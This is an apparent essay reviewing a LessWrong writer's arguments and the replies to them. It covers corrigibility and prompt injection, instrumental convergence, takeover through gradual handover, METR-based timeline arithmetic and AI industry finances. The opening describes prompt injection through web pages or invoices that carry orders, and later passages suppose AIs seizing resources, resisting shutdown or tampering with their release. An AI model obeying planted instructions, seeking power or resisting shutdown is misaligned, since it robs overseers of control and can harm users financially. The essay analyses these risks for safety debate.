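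tailcalled also pointed out that a general way to make an AI corrigible is to have it eagerly follow anything that looks like an instruction. Such an AI would be an easy target for prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the AI will read. This matters a great deal if the AI drives a car or makes payments based on what it finds on public websites.

The obvious solution is for the AI to obey its creators and ignore strangers. tailcalled agreed that this helps in many of the easiest cases. Developers could, for example, add examples of strangers trying to give orders to the training data and train the AI not to respond. However, a determined attacker will look for a case that the training missed. tailcalled thought that an AI with such enemies needs a defense that they can't predictably break, but didn't propose one.

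An AI can be corrigible to its designated overseers and ignore everyone else, so corrigibility and security don't inherently conflict. A real difficulty arises when orders from overseers and outsiders arrive in the same form. A shutdown switch on a separate circuit avoids this, because text on a web page can't trigger it. Everyday corrections are harder to protect, because an overseer will want to tell a payment system in plain words that it has the wrong account number, and a thief can write the same sentence in an invoice.

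## Instrumental convergence, takeover and timelines

People hope that homeostatic goals or corrigibility will keep an AI from gathering more power than its owners want. In the November 2022 post on instrumental convergence, tailcalled argues that people with this hope shouldn't try to remove the AI's pull toward power altogether, because that pull has the same source as the AI's usefulness.

The argument starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which are mathematical results about problem-solving methods. They imply that every method does equally well when we average over all possible tasks. This sounds absurd. On a test with questions like 2 + 2 and 3 × 2, working out the answers surely beats guessing. But the possible tasks also include a test that takes away a point for each correct answer. Someone who gets c answers right scores c on the ordinary test and −c on the reversed one, so their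 average is

$$\frac{c+(-c)}{2}=0$$

This is true for any c, so a guesser does as well as a mathematician.

The reversed test almost never comes up in real life. If 99 tests in 100 reward correct answers, someone who gets all 20 questions right averages 19.6 points, while a guesser who gets two right averages about 2. Arithmetic is useful because shops, kitchens and building sites all need the same sums done correctly. If tasks had no parts in common, tailcalled argues, each would need its own method and there would be no general intelligence.

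Many tasks also involve getting or keeping power, which tailcalled defines to include resources, so almost any highly capable system will be good at it. People want such systems. A program that can classify only one particular image is useless, and an AI that can earn money by itself is worth more than one that can't. In a darker example, tailcalled says the Chinese police state would probably like an AI that can break up rebellious social networks. The problem of how to direct that power remains unsolved.

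tailcalled explains progress in AI research in the same way. In theory, an ideal agent would simply maximize expected utility, but nobody can compute the best policy for realistic problems. Even a driver who meets 30 junctions with two ways to turn at each has more than a billion possible routes. Researchers therefore look for methods that handle common parts of problems cheaply. For instance, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image, work well because of how light behaves. Efficient search also tends to start from constraints instead of whole plans, as when a driver who has to cross a river looks for the bridges first. tailcalled concludes that even if intelligence has no simple core, researchers will reach general intelligence by piling up such tricks.

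The weakest step in this argument is from methods to motives. A system can be good at getting power without wanting it, just as an honest accountant can know how to embezzle without doing it. tailcalled treats shared methods and shared goals as two cases of instrumental convergence, and doubts that this changes the idea much. In another LessWrong discussion of the same claim, a commenter wouldn't call shared ways of reasoning instrumental convergence, and the person who had made the claim granted that people usually use the term for goals. The step does hold if the system is a consequentialist, because it will then use its ability to get power whenever that helps with its goal. tailcalled does expect general intelligences to be consequentialist, since so many problems can be solved by observing, modeling and searching. But that expectation is a further premise that doesn't follow from the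 no-free-lunch theorems.

### Replies to the 2022 post

The commenter leogao broadly agreed with the post and thought the same idea explained why alignment is so hard. In leogao's view, the same kind of thinking produces both what people want from a general AI and what they fear from it, so there is no separate dangerous part to remove. leogao saw a possible way out in the surprising effectiveness of less general systems, but would not rely on it.

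Another commenter, jacob_cannell, also agreed, but thought "power-seeking" was an unfortunate name and preferred "optionality-seeking". People who give up some income to spend time with friends gain invitations, support and business opportunities, and few of us would call that seeking power. jacob_cannell was hopeful because, if instrumental convergence applies to humans as well, nearly all of us benefit from having more options, whatever we value in the long run. An AI could therefore serve our long-term values without knowing them, by aiming to empower us.

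jacob_cannell admitted that the AI might also need a model of short-term values such as pleasure, and that it is hard to say whom it should empower. The second problem looks serious, because some power is relative. An AI can't give both candidates in an election a better chance of winning. People also close off options on purpose when they marry or promise to finish a job, and an AI that kept those options open for them would be working against them. leogao doubted the proposal but wanted to read it in more detail first. tailcalled didn't reply, which is a pity, since this was a direct attempt at the problem that the post had called unsolved.

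Someone in another LessWrong discussion proposed using the AI's own convergent goals instead. Two copies of an AI see different parts of a scene and must each name an object. If they name the same one, the designers release them into separate simulated worlds to do as they please. If they don't, the designers shut them down. Whatever the copies want, they have a reason to cooperate, because freedom helps with almost any goal. But another commenter pointed out that they have the same reason to tamper with whatever releases them. The proposer thought a mathematical proof that the code was correct could prevent this, and admitted assuming a conveniently simple environment.

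Erik Jenner accepted that a useful AI must seek some power but denied that it needs an unlimited amount. An AI building molecular machines needs laboratories and computers for its experiments. It might further raise its chance of success by killing everyone who could interfere. That extra chance is worth nothing to us, because we want the AI to let people shut it down if they try. Jenner therefore recommended working in parallel on aligning powerful systems and on finding ways to do the same jobs with systems that seek less power.

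tailcalled didn't "totally disagree" and made two points in reply. The first was that "limit power-seeking" is a poor guide to a solution, because it names only the absence of something people often want. It would be better to work out which kinds of power-seeking to limit. The second was that a corrigible AI might still gather resources and build powerful infrastructure, as long as it chose not to use them against the people it answers to.

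The second point is right about what corrigibility means, but it makes safety depend entirely on the AI's choice. If training doesn't reliably produce that choice, people will be safer if the AI has less infrastructure. Limits also don't always need a theory behind them. A company can cap an employee's credit card at $500 without deciding which purchases are wise. Jenner had already named resisting shutdown as one kind of power-seeking to rule out. The reply therefore doesn't refute Jenner's case for pursuing both approaches.

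Logan Zoellner disputed the post's basic premise, arguing that the no-free-lunch theorems apply only to a world at maximum entropy, which has no patterns. Our world has patterns, and general intelligence works because simple explanations tend to be true in it. Zoellner gave the example of an algorithm that has to be good at both playing Go and factoring large numbers. The two tasks share no subgoals, and a program running on an abstract computer has no resources to gather. Even so, an algorithm that favors simple hypotheses, as AIXI does, would beat one that tried every possible Go player and factoring method.

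tailcalled answered that "maximum entropy" is mostly another way of saying that tasks have nothing in common. Go itself is full of shared parts. Every game starts from the same empty grid, and patterns such as the ladder, a zigzag chase that can end in capture, come up in many different positions. Factoring uses none of this, which is why people use different algorithms for it. The two tasks do share a need for computing power. tailcalled also thought that AIXI would do worse than a program that checked which task it had and then either played Go or factored the number.

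That last remark misses Zoellner's point. Writing such a program requires already knowing how to play Go and factor numbers, and Zoellner was asking how a learner could discover those methods. A preference for simple explanations helps a learner find patterns, and shared subtasks make the patterns worth finding, so the two accounts are more compatible than either commenter acknowledged. The exchange ended with tailcalled unsure what Zoellner meant.

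### Takeover without a fight

In 2025 tailcalled raised the possibility that people might give control to AI systems that don't seek power. Responding to a question about AI takeover, tailcalled described a case in which humanity doesn't want control, and people are so impressed by how blameless the AI systems seem that they hand it over as fast as they can. The systems struggle with it and "try" only in the sense that they accept whatever tasks they get. tailcalled asked whether the question covered this case, or only cases in which the systems had to trick people or wrest control from them.

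tailcalled then asked about people who hand over control in the belief that they can take it back. They might be wrong, because the systems of power would become less and less suited to the ways humans interact with them. Imagine a city that lets an AI handle its building permits. After ten years the records are in a form that only software can use, the applications come from other AIs, and the clerks who knew the work have retired. The council can still vote to take the job back, but nobody in the building can do it.

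This possibility is important because it doesn't depend on most of the standard argument. The permit system has no hidden goal and never resists anyone, so someone could reject instrumental convergence entirely and still worry about a permanent loss of control. Carlsmith's estimate excludes such cases because it covers only systems that seek power.

A commenter in a separate discussion of human disempowerment gave perhaps the best reason for optimism. The commenter argued that if developers learn to make each AI faithful to the person it serves, people can ask their AIs where a proposed arrangement will lead, and the AIs will warn them if it would leave humans powerless. The other participant feared that AIs would be faithful to institutions instead, and that institutions serve people much less well than they seem to. The commenter agreed that aligning every AI to something like a charity's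 mission statement would cause trouble.

Good advice would help most in tailcalled's second case, where people make a factual mistake about whether they can reverse a decision. The city's adviser could tell the city to keep some clerks' skills current. Advice would help less in the first case, because people who want to be rid of control may go ahead despite the warning. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends partly on whether later generations, who never agreed to give up control, would want it back.

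### The 2051 calculation

tailcalled worked out a date for AI to solve alignment in 2025, in reply to someone who was asking about automating alignment research. The person had encouraged even those who disliked the idea to answer. tailcalled set the size of the job at 3.5 billion years, which is how long ago life on Earth began, and gave no reason for choosing that figure. The calculation starts from a time horizon of one hour:

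$$\log_2\left(\frac{3.5\text{ billion years}}{1\text{ hour}}\right)\approx 45$$

So it takes about 45 doublings to get from one to the other. METR had found that time horizons doubled every seven months, so 45 doublings would take about 26 years, which gives 2051. tailcalled ended the comment with "So whatever," after adding that this estimate understates the difficulty of aligning AI systems far more capable than people. tailcalled also thought it dubious to continue METR's trend through 45 doublings, and didn't know whether doing so made the date too early or too late.

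METR's newer figures bring the date much closer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. Getting from 27 hours to 3.5 billion years takes 40 doublings, or 12 years, so the same method now gives late 2038. Nearly all of the change comes from the faster doubling.

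Neither date is a forecast, mainly because nobody knows how long the task is. Thomas Kwa, an engineer at METR, made this point in the spring of 2025 and added that people don't agree on what good alignment research is. A time horizon also measures skilled human work, whereas the 3.5 billion years are calendar time, during which countless organisms evolved in parallel, and there were no skilled workers for most of that time. If we guess instead that alignment would take one expert a thousand years of continuous work, tailcalled's original method, without the newer figures, needs only 23 doublings and gives 2038.

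Kwa offered a more modest milestone, guessing that AI with a horizon of about one month would be automating large parts of AI development and the experimental side of alignment research. A working month is about 167 hours, less than three doublings from METR's latest figure, so at the current pace AI would reach it around September 2027. Reaching it would not mean that AI had solved alignment. Kwa thought success depended less on the exact horizon than on how much of the world's AI research effort goes to safety.

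The measurements also come mostly from software. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Even in software, the result depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI completing some jobs that would take a person months or years, including writing a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. An AI can test a compiler while writing it, but a proposed solution to alignment is much harder to test, and a system that succeeds half the time is of limited use if nobody can tell which of its solutions work.

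Then there is the shape of the trend. Greg Colbourn, commenting on *METR* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post about the original measurements, passed on an argument by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo expected the doublings themselves to speed up, with each one taking perhaps 10 percent less time than the last. If the first takes seven months, the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed

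$$7+7(0.9)+7(0.9)^2+\cdots=\frac{7}{1-0.9}=70\text{ months}$$

With this small change to the assumptions, tasks of every length, including 3.5 billion years, would be within reach by early 2031, twenty years sooner. Kwa estimates in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that a measured horizon is usually off by about a factor of two in either direction, which would move tailcalled's date by only seven months.

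There is good reason to expect growth in time horizons to speed up eventually. An appendix to METR's original paper, quoted in a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describes a general AI as having an "infinite" time horizon, because it could do any task that experts can do, however long. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. But this doesn't tell us when growth will speed up, and it could slow down first. *METR Time Horizons* found in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing. METR's November figure still works out at about tenfold a year.

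### If the companies fail first

In another comment, tailcalled asked whether lost goodwill and technical debt might cause all the AI companies to collapse and people to stop wanting to use AI. Technical debt is the accumulation of hasty software work that makes every later change harder.

People who predict a collapse more often cite financial risks. Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Losing*, a sceptical newsletter article from 2026, quotes a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. The five largest builders of data centers will spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026, outpacing their earnings, and some are borrowing to do so. If returns disappoint, lenders could pull back suddenly and leave suppliers unable to pay their debts.

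Investors were nervous by late 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index, fell 5.5 percent, and Reuters reported worries about financing and about returns on AI spending. Yet two weeks later Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Public goodwill toward AI looks less secure than demand for it. An AP-NORC poll in October found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast, but more than a billion people use it.

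A crash also needn't end AI development. In a separate discussion of AI companies' finances, a commenter expected larger firms to buy the ones that failed, and people to keep using AI under the surviving brands. The companies probably wouldn't all fail at once either. The crash tailcalled describes, in which people stop wanting AI, would be harder to recover from, because a buyer can pay off a company's debts but can't easily make people want its product. So far there is little sign of people giving up AI. A financial crash could still slow the doublings by making computing harder to pay for, and neither the 2051 nor the 2038 date allows for that.
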